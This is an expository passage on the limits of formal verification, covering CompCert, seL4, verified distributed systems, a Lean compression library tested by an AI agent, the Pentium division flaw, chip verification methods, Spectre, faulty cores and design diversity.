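According to AbsInt, which sells CompCert, MTU qualified the compiler in November 2017 under the nuclear software standard IEC 60880. Qualification means showing that a tool is reliable enough for a particular safety-critical job. Kästner and colleagues describe how MTU combined the proof with other evidence. It used a test suite for the program that prepares the source files, and a validator called Valex to compare the final machine code with CompCert's assembly code. It also ran a general compiler test suite, and tested the finished software on a simulator before using it on a real engine.

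The proof gave MTU enough confidence to switch on optimisations, which it had left off with the old compiler. The calculated worst-case processor load was about 28 per cent lower than with the old compiler.

Framatome uses CompCert in its reactor protection platform, but Berard and Kreckel write that a verified translation "does not and will not obsolete" validation of the complete system. In their view, verified translation gives engineers a reason to trust simulations and other analyses of the diagrams, and helps when they make small changes later.

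Aviation took longer. In early 2026, 18 years after its first public release, CompCert was qualified for a computer on the ATR 42 and 72, two regional airliners. AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) describes this as the first time that applicants could claim credit for using a compiler under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software. Applicants can replace some tests of the machine code with proofs about the source code. AbsInt has a commercial interest in presenting this as a breakthrough, but the credit is narrow and specific. The CompCert project called the qualification "a huge effort".

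seL4 has had a different route into use. Its best-known trial was in a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which Boeing flew an unmanned helicopter with seL4 on its mission computer. That was a research demonstration, so it is weaker evidence of regulatory acceptance than CompCert's qualifications.

The seL4 proofs now cover several types of processor, but the check of the binary is available only for 32-bit ARM and RISC-V, so users of 64-bit ARM or Intel chips still have to trust the compiler. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists work in progress on a new scheduler, protection against timing leaks, and a version for multicore processors. Proofs about programs that run at the same time are much harder, and the 2009 proof avoided most of that difficulty by assuming a single core.

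## Bugs found in formally verified software

The proofs of CompCert and seL4 depend on long lists of assumptions, and both programs contain unverified code. Researchers who tested these and other verified programs found bugs in all of them, but almost none in the parts that the proofs cover.

### How Csmith tests compilers

The best-known testing campaign used Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Yang, Chen and colleagues built it at the University of Utah and spent three years testing compilers with it (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011).

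Csmith generates a program, several compilers translate it, and a script runs each translation and compares the outputs. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of its variables. If the translations from two compilers print the same checksum and the translation from a third prints a different one, the third compiler is probably at fault. This comparison would miss a mistake that all the compilers shared. But nobody has to work out the correct answer in advance, which would be impractical because the programs that exposed the most bugs were about 81 kilobytes long, or 27 pages at 3,000 characters a page.

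The comparison works only if a program has a single correct output. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as adding 1 to the largest value a signed variable can hold, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler can choose between several options. Two correct compilers could produce different outputs for a program that contained any of these. Csmith therefore checks each piece of code as it writes it. It replaces ordinary arithmetic with functions that guard against overflow and uses remainders to keep array positions in range, so position 17 in an array of five places becomes position 2. If it is about to add a variable to the result of a function that might change that variable, it discards the function call and tries something else, because the answer would depend on which part the compiler evaluated first.

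One of the bugs was in the version of GCC that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1. A five-line function stored 1 in a signed one-byte variable and 255 in an unsigned one, then tested whether the first was greater than the second. The compiled version returned true. The bits that represent 255 in an unsigned byte represent −1 in a signed byte, and 1 is greater than −1.

### What Csmith found

The Utah team reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, its main open-source rival. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. The five commercial compilers did both within a few hours of testing. GCC's developers gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority, which holds up a release.

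The existing test suites for GCC and LLVM had missed these bugs. Adding Csmith's programs to those suites barely increased the share of the compilers' own code that the tests ran, so the existing tests had probably run most of the faulty code, but not under the combinations of conditions that triggered the bugs.

CompCert was one of the 11 compilers. Csmith found six cases of silent wrong code in its front end, the part that reads C and works out each value's type. In one, a function returned the result of −1 <= (1 && x). The expression in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the function should return 1, but CompCert 1.6 for PowerPC processors returned 0. A compiler would get 0 if it treated the comparison as unsigned, because the bits for −1 would then mean 4,294,967,295. Nobody had proved this part of the front end correct. Partly in response, Leroy extended the proof to cover C's rules for converting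 between integer types.

Two other bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor. CompCert used an instruction to reserve 44,432 bytes of memory for a function, but the instruction's 16-bit field is too small for that number. The formal description left out this limit, so the proof still succeeded. The assembler rejected the number, as CompCert's developers had assumed it would for any number that was too large.

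By early 2011 the team had spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert with Csmith. CompCert's development version was then the only compiler tested in which Csmith could not find wrong-code errors. Csmith had found bugs in every other compiler's middle stages, where most optimisation happens, but none in CompCert's, which Leroy and his colleagues had proved correct.

John Regehr, a member of the Utah team, tested CompCert again after it had gained new features, including inlining, which replaces a call to a function with a copy of its contents. He ran a million random programs through version 2.0 without inlining, and another million through version 2.1 with heavy inlining. He found no wrong code produced by CompCert in either run. GCC and Clang (the C compiler built on LLVM), tested for comparison with their optimisations switched off, did almost as well. GCC mistranslated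 one program in the first run, and Clang mistranslated none.

Leroy said that Csmith had also helped him find many cases in which CompCert stopped with an internal error. CompCert's theorem allows this because it applies only when compilation succeeds. Random tests are therefore useful for checking whether the compiler works at all on unusual programs, which the theorem does not guarantee.

### CompCert's later bugs

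Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, reviewed bug fixes in CompCert and two of its offshoots. None of the bugs were in the proved parts. Two were in the front end, in rules that few real programs depend on. Most were in the last stage, which turns CompCert's internal list of instructions into text for the assembler.

This last stage has a separate case for each instruction, and a mistake in a rarely used case can remain for years. For some instructions that multiply two numbers and add a third, CompCert printed the numbers in the wrong order. CompCert-KVX, an offshoot for a Kalray processor, printed "and" where it should have printed "nand", which gives the opposite answer for every bit. Its developers found that bug by compiling random programs. A more serious bug affected four families of processors. When CompCert generated code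 to copy a block of memory, it tested incorrectly whether two values shared a register, and could produce wrong code without warning.

Some errors had done no harm yet. The formal descriptions of several instructions omitted some registers that those instructions overwrite, but at the time CompCert never kept anything important in those registers. If a developer had added a common optimisation that leaves a function's return address in a register instead of saving it to memory, one of these instructions could have overwritten the address on some processors and sent the program to the wrong place. Coq would still have accepted a proof that the optimisation was correct.

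Monniaux and Boulmé found no bugs caused by Coq itself or by the tool that turns Coq code into a working compiler. Coq had averaged about one critical bug a year, but they thought it very unlikely that an honest programmer would unknowingly run into one. They thought researchers pay a lot of attention to removing such tools from the trusted base, but that checking CompCert's descriptions of processors against real ones would improve reliability more. CompCert's record supports this view. *Testing a Formally Verified Compiler* (2023) describes how developers combine tests with proofs as they extend CompCert.

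### Three verified distributed systems

In a distributed system, several computers keep copies of the same data so that the service continues if one of them fails. They agree on what the data is by following a protocol, a set of rules that is hard to implement correctly. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code, tested it with network and disk faults, and spent more than eight months looking for bugs, particularly protocol bugs. They found 16 bugs, but none were protocol bugs.

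| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the proved program to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | A crash at the wrong moment destroys the saved data |
| Tools that run the verification | 3 | A build tool reports success after the prover has crashed |
| Specification | 2 | A program can carry out the same request twice and still pass |

Chapar had a bug of the most common type. It promises causal consistency, which means that anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause. If one user posts a question and another answers it, no reader should find the answer without the question. In the test that broke this promise, client A first set an entry called "key" to "NA" and then changed it to "Request". Client B read the request and stored "Reply" in a second entry. The server used by client C then went through these steps:

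1. It received A's first update and set the entry to "NA".
2. It received A's second update and changed the entry to "Request".
3. It received B's update and stored "Reply".
4. It received a second copy of A's first update and changed the entry back to "NA".

Client C could now read the reply but not the request. Before applying an update, the server checked that it had already applied everything the update depended on, and an old update always passes that check. The protocol was designed for a reliable network, on which no message arrives twice, and the proof was correct for such a network. However, Chapar sent its messages by UDP, an internet standard that allows duplicates.

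Two bugs in IronFleet's tools were more alarming because together they made verification meaningless. The download included a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed whenever it started. The build tool was supposed to detect such crashes, but it stopped parsing the verifier's output at a summary line that showed no errors, before the line that reported the crash. It would then approve any program, even one that asserted something false. The faults were in a few lines of supporting code, not in the prover's logic.

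A specification bug in IronFleet led to a disagreement. When a client receives no reply, it sends its request again, and the server should recognise the repeat and not carry out the request twice. IronFleet did this correctly, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the feature, and the changed program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers confirmed the gap but said they had known about it and had never meant the specification to cover repeats, and they added a comment to the code saying so. Either way, a user who took "verified" to include protection against repeats would have been wrong.

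One bug complicates the finding that the proved code had no bugs. In Verdi, a server that had fallen behind could request the log entries it had missed from another server. The function that collected these entries came from proved code and called itself once per entry. When the lagging server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory and crashed the healthy server. The function would have returned the correct result with enough memory, but the proof did not cover memory use. Fonseca and colleagues count this among the 11 bugs in the connecting code.

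### Defects in and around seL4

Developers can build seL4 for different processors and with different features, but only some of these configurations have proofs. According to the notes for version 13.0.0 (seL4, 2024), its security fixes affected only configurations or areas of the kernel without a formal proof. One fix, for Arm processors with several cores and support for virtual machines, addressed a bug that let a program with the right permissions make the kernel follow a null pointer and crash. The 2009 proof rules out this type of error in verified configurations.

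In November 2025 the seL4 project fixed another crash, which affected Intel-compatible processors with virtual machine support switched on (seL4, 2025). The bug was in every version from 4.0.0 to 13.0.0, and again it affected only unverified configurations. The name seL4 can therefore mislead buyers, especially of multicore products, because the proofs still cover only a single core (Heiser, 2026).

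Extending the proofs still reveals bugs, as it did in 2009. In July 2026 the seL4 project announced that it had finished a proof for a newer scheduling configuration on 64-bit RISC-V processors and that the one for 64-bit Arm was unfinished. It said that work on these proofs had uncovered several of the issues fixed in version 16.0.0 (seL4, 2026).

For seL4 version 17.0.0, the team fixed more problems in unverified configurations. It also audited code that is part of verified configurations but outside the scope of their proofs. In its announcement, the team thanked Anthropic for reporting several of the issues.

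### A verified compression program in Lean

AI agents can now both test and write verified software. In 2026, ten agents built lean-zip, a version of the widely used zlib compression library, and proved it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original data.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip that spring. The author removed the theorems and documentation because the AI agent testing the code might have given up early if it knew the code was verified. The agent, a version of Claude, ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs to find ones that crash it. After almost 106 million runs, the agent had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it had found two bugs.

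The first bug was in the code that reads ZIP archives, about which the agents had proved nothing. An archive states the size of each file it contains, and lean-zip used that size without checking it. A 156-byte archive that listed a file of several exabytes made the program request more memory than the computer had and crash. The ordinary unzip program compares the stated size with the real one first.

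The second was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime allocates 24 + n bytes of memory, using the extra 24 for bookkeeping. On a 64-bit computer, numbers wrap round to zero at 2⁶⁴, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, 24 + n is 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes, and the program can read a whole file into them, overwriting whatever is next in memory. The bug was in every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026, and a fix was awaiting approval when the post appeared.

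Neither bug contradicts the theorem about compression. That theorem applies only to files that lean-zip itself compressed, whereas an attacker can send a file that no compressor would produce. The theorem also models data as a mathematical list of bytes, which has no size limit.

The blog post presents the lack of memory errors in the verified code as the remarkable result. This is good evidence for writing such software in Lean but weaker evidence for the value of the proofs, because Lean's ordinary rules prevent most memory errors whether or not anyone proves a theorem about the program. Claude's own assessment credited those rules. The tools in this campaign mainly looked for crashes and memory faults, so a program that decompressed a file to the wrong contents without crashing could have gone undetected.

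### How much a tester's silence is worth

If a compiler mistranslated three programs in every million, a test of a million programs would find at least one error about 95 per cent of the time. Each of Regehr's clean runs therefore makes an error rate much above three in a million unlikely for programs like those Csmith generates. In 2011 those programs had no floating-point numbers, text strings, recursion or dynamically allocated memory, so six years of processor time without a wrong result provided no evidence about how CompCert handled them.

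Finding no bugs with a tester is also weaker evidence of correctness once developers have used that tester to fix their bugs. LLVM had no correctness proof, but in one experiment its rate of wrong code fell from 0.03 per cent of tests in version 2.7 to 0.0002 per cent, or about two in a million, in version 2.8, after its developers had fixed many of the bugs that Csmith found. The newest version of GCC in the same experiment produced wrong code in about 54 tests per million.

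Berard and Kreckel write that tests with generated programs have confirmed that CompCert's bug rate is orders of magnitude below that of ordinary compilers. The raw counts show a smaller difference. Of the bugs the Utah team found, Fonseca and colleagues count 11 in CompCert and 79 in GCC, but the team did not test all compilers equally. The difference is much clearer for silent errors in the optimising stages, which Csmith found in every compiler except CompCert.

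A proof applies to every program, so random tests are useful for checking its assumptions, such as Leroy's formal definition of C, rather than its logic. GCC's developers interpreted the C standard separately, so if Leroy had seriously misunderstood it, his compiler and GCC would probably have produced different results in the tests.

### Why the remaining bugs are at the edges

Part of the explanation is that a developer has to make two matching mistakes to get a bug into proved code, one in the code and one in the specification or the tools, while one mistake is enough in unproved code. Once a proof has removed the bugs from the middle of a program, any that remain must be elsewhere.

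The edges are also hard to get right. CompCert's developers left memory copying and a few similar operations unproved because their memory model could not easily describe them. The model treats each variable as a separate block, whereas a real processor has one long row of addresses. Operations that are hard to describe precisely are often hard to program correctly too. People must also keep two descriptions consistent by hand at the edges, such as the list of registers in CompCert's formal model and the code that uses them.

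Proving a distributed system's protocols correct may prevent only a small share of its bugs. Fonseca and colleagues looked at a year of bug reports for four mature distributed systems that had no proofs. Only 12 of the 555 bugs, about 2 per cent, were in the protocols, the part that researchers had proved correct in the prototypes. Another 230 were in the code that stores data on a single machine, and 160 were in management tools. A protocol bug may do more damage than most of these.

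Fonseca and colleagues recommend directly testing the parts that a proof relies on but doesn't cover, and they built tools that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs they found. One tool disables random pieces of a verified program's code and then runs the verifier again. If the program still passes, the specification may be missing a requirement. For one of IronFleet's functions, the tool needed an average of 377 attempts to disable the protection against repeated requests in a way that the verifier accepted.

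## How chip makers decide that a design is correct

The proofs about CompCert and seL4 assume that the processor carries out its instructions correctly. In 1994 users of Intel's Pentium, which had been on sale for about a year, learned that it sometimes divided wrongly. Chip makers already tested their designs heavily, but this expensive error gave them a reason to try proof as well.

### The Pentium division error

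Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College, was counting primes and summing the reciprocals of twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2). Nicely (2011) recounts in *Pentium FDIV flaw* that one of his totals disagreed with a published value in June 1994. He spent months searching his 3,000 lines of code, and for a while he blamed a bug he found in his compiler. In October he noticed that a Pentium and an older Intel 486 gave different sums. He traced the difference to a pair of primes beginning with 824,633,702,441, whose reciprocal the Pentium got wrong. The error also appeared in a spreadsheet and on a display computer in an office supply shop, and it disappeared when he switched off the part of the chip that handles decimals.

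Nicely had calculated every reciprocal twice to catch errors, once with the processor's built-in arithmetic and once with a separate high-precision program. But that program also used the built-in arithmetic in places, so the fault corrupted both results in a common-cause failure. The comparison with a different processor exposed the fault.

Tim Coe, an engineer who designed similar circuits, worked out a much worse example:

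| 4195835 / 3145727 | Quotient |
|---|---|
| Correct | 1.333820449136241 |
| Flawed Pentium | 1.333739068902038 |

Multiplying the quotient by 3145727 and subtracting the result from 4195835 should leave 0. The flawed chip gave 256.

Intel estimated that the error affected one random division in 8.77 billion, and that a typical user would encounter it once every 27,000 years. These figures imply that a typical user does about 900 divisions a day. A program doing a million random divisions a second would hit an error about every two and a half hours. IBM, which had a competing processor, claimed that customers could see errors every few days. Nicely's view was closer to Intel's, and he thought a wrong result on a Pentium was at least a thousand times more likely to come from software.

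Intel's handling of the problem made it worse. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) recounts that the company had found the error in its own tests that spring and quietly corrected later chips. After the error became public, Intel replaced chips only for customers who could convince one of its engineers that they needed the accuracy. IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers on 12 December. About a week later, Intel agreed to replace every flawed chip and put the cost at $475 million.

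### Five missing entries in a table

In ordinary long division, each digit of the answer must be right before the next step can begin. The Pentium used a method called SRT, which allows negative digits, so a later digit can correct an earlier one. To divide 87 by 3, for example, one could guess 3 for the tens digit, which is too high because 87 − 90 leaves −3. A units digit of −1 corrects it, giving 30 − 1 = 29.

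The Pentium divided in base 4 with digits from −2 to 2. At each step it used the first few bits of the divisor and the remainder to look up a digit, q, in a table. It subtracted q times the divisor from the remainder and multiplied the result by 4. If r is the remainder divided by the divisor, one step turns r into 4(r − q).

The method works as long as r stays between −8/3 and 8/3. It stays there if each digit q is within 2/3 of r, because the next r is 4 × (r − q), and 4 × 2/3 = 8/3. When r is 2.6, the correct digit is 2, and the next r is 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. An empty table entry gives 0 instead, which makes the next r 4 × 2.6 = 10.4. Even the largest digit, 2, then makes the following r 4 × 8.4 = 33.6, so later digits can never correct the error.

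The table had 2,048 entries, and the designers left those they believed the division would never reach at 0. *Intel's $475 million error* reports 16 entries that should have held 2, found by reading the table off the chip under a microscope. Eleven were harmless, but divisions could reach the other five. To save time, the Pentium stored carries separately and did not add them in fully at each step, so a lookup could land one row too low. The designers had to shift the table's boundary to allow for this, and apparently shifted it the wrong way. The errors were so rare because reaching one of the five entries takes an unlikely run of carries.

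Intel instead said that a script had dropped a few entries while loading the table into the design. The microscope evidence counts against this, because the missing entries follow the line that a mathematical mistake would have produced. Intel fixed the error by putting 2 in all the unused entries, which also made the table's circuit about a third smaller.

### Why testing every input is impossible

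Two 64-bit inputs have 2¹²⁸ possible combinations, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A million machines, each testing a billion combinations a second, would take about 10¹⁶ years to test them all, roughly 780,000 times the age of the universe. Some processor instructions take 80-bit inputs, and *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) gives the number of combinations for a pair of them as 2¹⁶⁰.

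Random tests could have found the Pentium error, though. About 26 billion random divisions give a 95 per cent chance of hitting an error that affects one in 8.77 billion. A 60-megahertz Pentium, at around 40 clock cycles per division, could do that many in about five hours. But before a chip exists, engineers can only simulate it. Intel's simulation of the whole Core i7, a processor launched in 2008, ran at 2 or 3 clock cycles a second. Even at one division per cycle, one simulator would have needed around 300 years to run that many. Simulating a single part of the chip is much faster, so engineers do most of their testing that way.

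### Five ways to check a design

Engineers describe a chip in a programming language, specifying what each of its memory cells will hold after the next clock tick. Other programs turn this description into logic gates and then into a layout for the factory. Chip makers have five main ways of checking the result.

| Method | What goes in | What it establishes | Where it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
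| Simulation with coverage targets | The design, a reference model and a list of situations to test | The design matched the model on the inputs tried | Almost all inputs remain untried |
| Equivalence checking | Two versions of a design | Both versions give the same outputs | Both may contain the same mistake, and very different versions are hard to compare |
| Model checking | The design and a rule it must obey | The design can never break the rule | Each extra bit of memory can double the number of states |
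| Symbolic simulation | The design and a specification, with letters for input values | The outputs are right for every value of the letters | The formulas can grow too large to store |
| Theorem proving | A mathematical model of the design and a theorem about it | The theorem holds for the model | Experts need a lot of time, and the model may not match the chip |

When engineers simulate a design with coverage targets, they list situations such as "two threads write to the same register at once". They then run random inputs, weighted towards unusual cases, until each situation has occurred. They hope the same inputs will also trigger situations nobody listed. Kaivola and colleagues call this very powerful in practice, but the last few targets can be extremely hard to hit. A target of using every filled entry in the Pentium's table would have missed the error, because the faulty entries were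 among those the designers thought they could ignore.

Equivalence checking is useful whenever software or an engineer rewrites part of a design. For example, a circuit for "a or b, but not both" could calculate (a or b) and not (a and b), or (a and not b) or (b and not a). A SAT solver can search for values of a and b that make the two circuits give different outputs, and prove that there are none. If the Pentium's table was already wrong when the designers calculated it, this check would only have confirmed that the gates reproduced the wrong table.

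A model checker is a program that explores every state a design can reach and checks whether any of them breaks a given rule. For a traffic-light controller, the rule might be that two crossing roads never both have a green light. If the program finds a state that breaks the rule, it lists the steps that lead there. A circuit with only 300 one-bit memory cells can have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, so engineers check small parts or search only a limited number of clock cycles. The limited search is good for finding bugs, and Intel has used it this way, but it cannot rule out errors that take more cycles to appear.

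Symbolic simulation runs a circuit on letters instead of numbers. If the inputs to a one-bit adder are a and b, the outputs are the formulas "a or b, but not both" for the sum and "a and b" for the carry, so one run covers all four possible inputs. With 128 letters, one run can cover every pair of 64-bit inputs. Intel's software stores the formulas as binary decision diagrams, which work like flow charts of yes-or-no questions. These diagrams become too large to handle for multiplication and division, so engineers split those operations into stages and verify each stage.

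The computer scientist Randal Bryant used such diagrams to check that a division table keeps the remainder in range, the condition that the Pentium's table violated. The mathematician Alan Edelman was unsure whether Bryant's program would have worked directly on the Pentium, but he warned readers not to conclude that SRT dividers are too complicated to test.

Theorem proving suits arguments that cover any number of steps. The argument above that r stays between −8/3 and 8/3 is a small example. If r is in range before one step and the table is correct, r is in range after that step, and so after all of them. A proof assistant checks the reasoning, and its users rely on its small proof kernel, as mathematicians do when they use one.

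### Proofs at AMD and Intel

AMD, Intel's main rival, turned to theorem proving soon after the Pentium error. J Moore, Tom Lynch and Matt Kaufmann used ACL2 to prove the division method of AMD's K5 processor correct. David Russinoff and colleagues at AMD later proved results about the detailed design of the Athlon's floating-point units. According to ACL2's developers, this work exposed bugs that about 80 million test calculations had missed, and AMD fixed them before making the chip.

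Engineers have also used ACL2 to check microcode, the small built-in programs that carry out a processor's more complicated instructions. *Microcode Verification* describes a processor model that runs about 250,000 microcode operations a second. Engineers can therefore test the same model they write proofs about, which helps them find mismatches between it and the chip.

John Harrison, the creator of HOL Light, joined Intel in 1998 and used that proof assistant to verify arithmetic for its Itanium processors. Itanium had no complete division circuit, so it divided using short programs that started from a rough reciprocal and improved it by repeated multiplication. Harrison proved that such programs round their answers correctly. For square roots, he showed that a general error bound guaranteed correct rounding for all but a small set of difficult inputs, and then checked those individually.

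Working practice changed most with the Core i7, when engineers dropped coverage testing for the execution cluster, the part of the chip that carries out more than 2,700 kinds of basic operation. They still used simulation early on, but Kaivola and colleagues verified the cluster with symbolic simulation and hand-written invariants (conditions that remain true after every clock cycle). The verification took about 20 person-years, with five to eight people working on it at a time.

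The proofs relied on assumptions about the signals arriving from the rest of the processor. The team converted each assumption into a small program that checked simulations of the whole chip and reported any violation. These checks revealed many assumptions that needed correction, so the proofs still depended on some testing.

Five bugs got past the formal verification. Whole-chip simulation caught two. The other three reached manufactured chips, but Intel corrected them before the processor was ready for production. Kaivola and colleagues blame incorrect specifications for three of the five bugs and unfinished verification work for the other two. In one case, the design and its specification had both inherited material from an earlier project and lacked the same intended change. In another, the cluster followed the agreed rules for communicating with the memory system, but those rules produced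 the wrong kind of error message.

Fewer bugs reached silicon in this cluster than in any other. This is encouraging but not a controlled comparison, because symbolic simulation works particularly well on execution units and Intel had been verifying similar ones for years. Kaivola and colleagues also explain why other projects find it hard to replace tests gradually. Coverage testing has to exercise the whole design to have a chance of catching unexpected problems, so proving one piece correct eliminates hardly any tests.

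### First chips that fail

A design achieves first-silicon success when the first manufactured version is good enough for production. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, 5 per cent of respondents working on chips with a fixed design reported this, down from 14.4 per cent in 2024. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* describes the 2024 figure as the lowest in more than twenty years. It adds that a set of masks, the stencils for printing a chip, costs tens of millions of dollars for the most advanced designs.

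Siemens sells verification software, so it benefits from the impression that verification is getting harder. It also wrote the survey questions and analysed the answers, although a separate company ran the survey. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), from Siemens' training site, reports 320 participants on such projects, so five per cent would be about 16 people.

Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that Siemens changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so figures from earlier decades are not directly comparable. The 2024 and 2026 surveys used the same approach, and the drop between them is probably too large to be chance alone, but a different mix of projects could explain part of it. Designs also fail for many reasons, including power and timing problems, so 5 per cent does not mean that 95 per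 cent of designs contained logical errors.

Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* suggests that more failures now come from interactions between hardware, built-in software and power management. A product can fail this way even when each block is correct and every formal check succeeds. The Core i7's faulty rules for communicating with memory were a problem of this kind. The survey cannot establish that the increase in such failures caused the decline.

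### AI agents that verify chips

AI is already common in chip verification, though mostly for individual tasks. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8 per cent of all 604 participants in the same survey said they used AI beyond trials, but only 9.0 per cent said it was part of their whole verification process. The survey's broad definition of AI included older machine-learning methods.

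Cadence has claimed that its AI agents can make one round of verification over 40 times faster, and Synopsys has claimed a speedup of up to 50 times over its own older process. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) found that all such figures came from vendors or their customers and measured different things. It also reports that established simulators and formal tools still check what the agents produce.

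Researchers have described smaller results in more detail. *UCAgent* (2026) reports that an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 found three previously unknown bugs in a floating-point adder, all involving special values. The agent could not handle a 155,408-line module by itself, but finished within eight hours with human help. In *Agentic AI-based Coverage Closure for Formal Verification* (2026), Pothireddypalli, Raman and colleagues had agents find gaps in a set of formal checks and write new properties to fill them. Coverage rose on open-source designs and on designs from Infineon, the chip maker where most of the team worked.

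An agent that writes properties based on the design instead of the requirements could increase coverage while confirming the design's mistakes. Wrong specifications were the main reason that bugs escaped verification on the Core i7, so engineers still have to review what the agents write.

### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that steal data by exploiting the methods processors normally use to save time. A processor often reaches a point where a program could continue in two ways, depending on a value that has not arrived from memory. It predicts which way the program will go, continues that way, and discards the results if the prediction was wrong.

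One form of Spectre works like this:

1. A program checks that a position is inside an array before it reads from that position. The attacker supplies valid positions until the processor predicts that the check will succeed.
2. The attacker supplies a position outside the array, where a secret number is stored, say 83.
3. The processor runs ahead, reads the 83 and uses it to fetch entry 83 of a second table.
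4. The check fails, and the processor discards both results. But entry 83 is still in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data.
5. The attacker times how long it takes to read each entry of the second table. Entry 83 is the fastest, which reveals the secret.

Meltdown let an ordinary program read the operating system's memory. The affected processors, mostly Intel's, blocked the forbidden read, but only after later instructions had used the data and left traces in the cache.

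The specification of a processor's instructions defines what its registers and memory should contain after each instruction, but not how long the instruction takes or what stays in the cache. The attacked processors ended up with the correct registers and memory, so even a perfect proof that they met this specification would not have revealed either problem. Proof can address such leaks only if somebody first specifies what a processor may reveal through timing. Researchers have since proposed such specifications.

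### When one chip is wrong and the design is right

Verifying a design also does not detect defects in individual chips. Factories test each chip, but some faults appear only at certain temperatures or voltages, or develop with age. In *Cores That Don't Count* (2021), Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported finding a few faulty cores (the separate processing units on a chip) per several thousand machines. These cores gave wrong answers without warning.

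One of Google's cores made mistakes when encrypting data and matching mistakes when decrypting it, so a test that did both on that core would pass. Other machines could not read the encrypted data. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), by Harish Dixit and colleagues at Facebook, describes a core that calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. Software used such calculations to work out file sizes, so it treated some files as empty, and data went missing.

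Facebook found hundreds of faulty processors among hundreds of thousands of machines. Such faults matter little to most individual owners, but a company with a million processors has to expect them. Rerunning a calculation on a different core can catch them, but this would not have exposed the Pentium's division error, because every chip with the flawed table gave the same wrong quotient.

### Corrections after release

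Chip makers publish lists of known faults, called errata. According to *Intel's $475 million error*, Intel's 1995 list for the Pentium had 21 entries, including the division error. Many errata either don't affect ordinary users or have software workarounds. In 1997, for example, users discovered that a short sequence of instructions could freeze a Pentium until someone restarted it, and an operating system update solved the problem. Makers can also restrict how customers use a faulty chip. When some of Intel's earlier 386 processors multiplied 32-bit numbers unreliably, the company sold them with the label "16 BIT S/W ONLY".

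Intel could not change the Pentium's microcode after manufacture. The Pentium Pro, which followed in 1995, had room for up to 60 replacement microinstructions, which the computer loaded each time it started. Intel had added this feature for its own testing, but the division error made it obvious that the feature was also useful for repairs. Processor makers have since used microcode updates to address problems ranging from the Spectre vulnerability to incorrect voltages.

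Protection against Spectre required changes to operating systems and compilers as well as updates to the chips, and some of these changes made computers slower. An update also cannot repair a physically defective core, so the owner has to identify it and stop using it. Replacing every chip, as Intel did in 1994, is the most complete remedy for a faulty design, but it is expensive and the maker must have a corrected version ready.

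## Independent reimplementation and design diversity

A second Pentium would have given Nicely the same wrong reciprocal, but an older 486 exposed the error. Engineers sometimes set up this kind of comparison deliberately through design diversity, in which separate teams build versions of a system in the hope that they will fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), mention an early use on the railways around Gothenburg in Sweden, where two programs controlled the signals and the lights turned red whenever the programs disagreed. Mathematicians do much the same when they write a new program to repeat a colleague's search.

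### What agreement is evidence of

If two programs each get one answer in a thousand wrong and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about once in a million answers. When there are many possible wrong answers, they will give the same wrong answer even less often. But two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so agreement on a 16-digit number is better evidence than agreement on "no".

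The one-in-a-million figure is appealing because ordinary testing can rarely establish a failure rate that low. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, calculate that 99 per cent confidence that a program fails at most once in 1,000 uses requires about 4,600 uses without a failure. By the same reasoning, a limit of one failure in a million would require about 4.6 million. If two versions failed independently, engineers could test each one a few thousand times and multiply the failure rates.

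Two versions fail independently if learning that one has failed on an input does not change the probability that the other fails on it. Teams can lose this independence by sharing a specification, a textbook or a compiler.

Even identical copies of a program can protect against some failures. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of fault-tolerant Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely synchronised machines. The system survived 82 per cent of software failures, because many occurred only when a machine was in a particular temporary state. Identical copies do not protect against a wrong table or a misunderstood requirement.

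### Why separately written programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), two researchers at NASA, showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that programs can fail on the same inputs even if their programmers share nothing but the task. Eckhardt and Lee imagined all the programs that a population of programmers might write for one specification. For each input x, let t(x) be the share of those programs that fail on x. Later writers call t the difficulty function.

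Consider a nuclear reactor with two protection programs, either of which can shut it down. The protection fails only if both programs fail in the same emergency. The probability of this follows in three steps:

1. Choose two programs at random from the population. On a given input x, each fails with probability t(x). The choice of one has no influence on the choice of the other, so both fail with probability t(x)².
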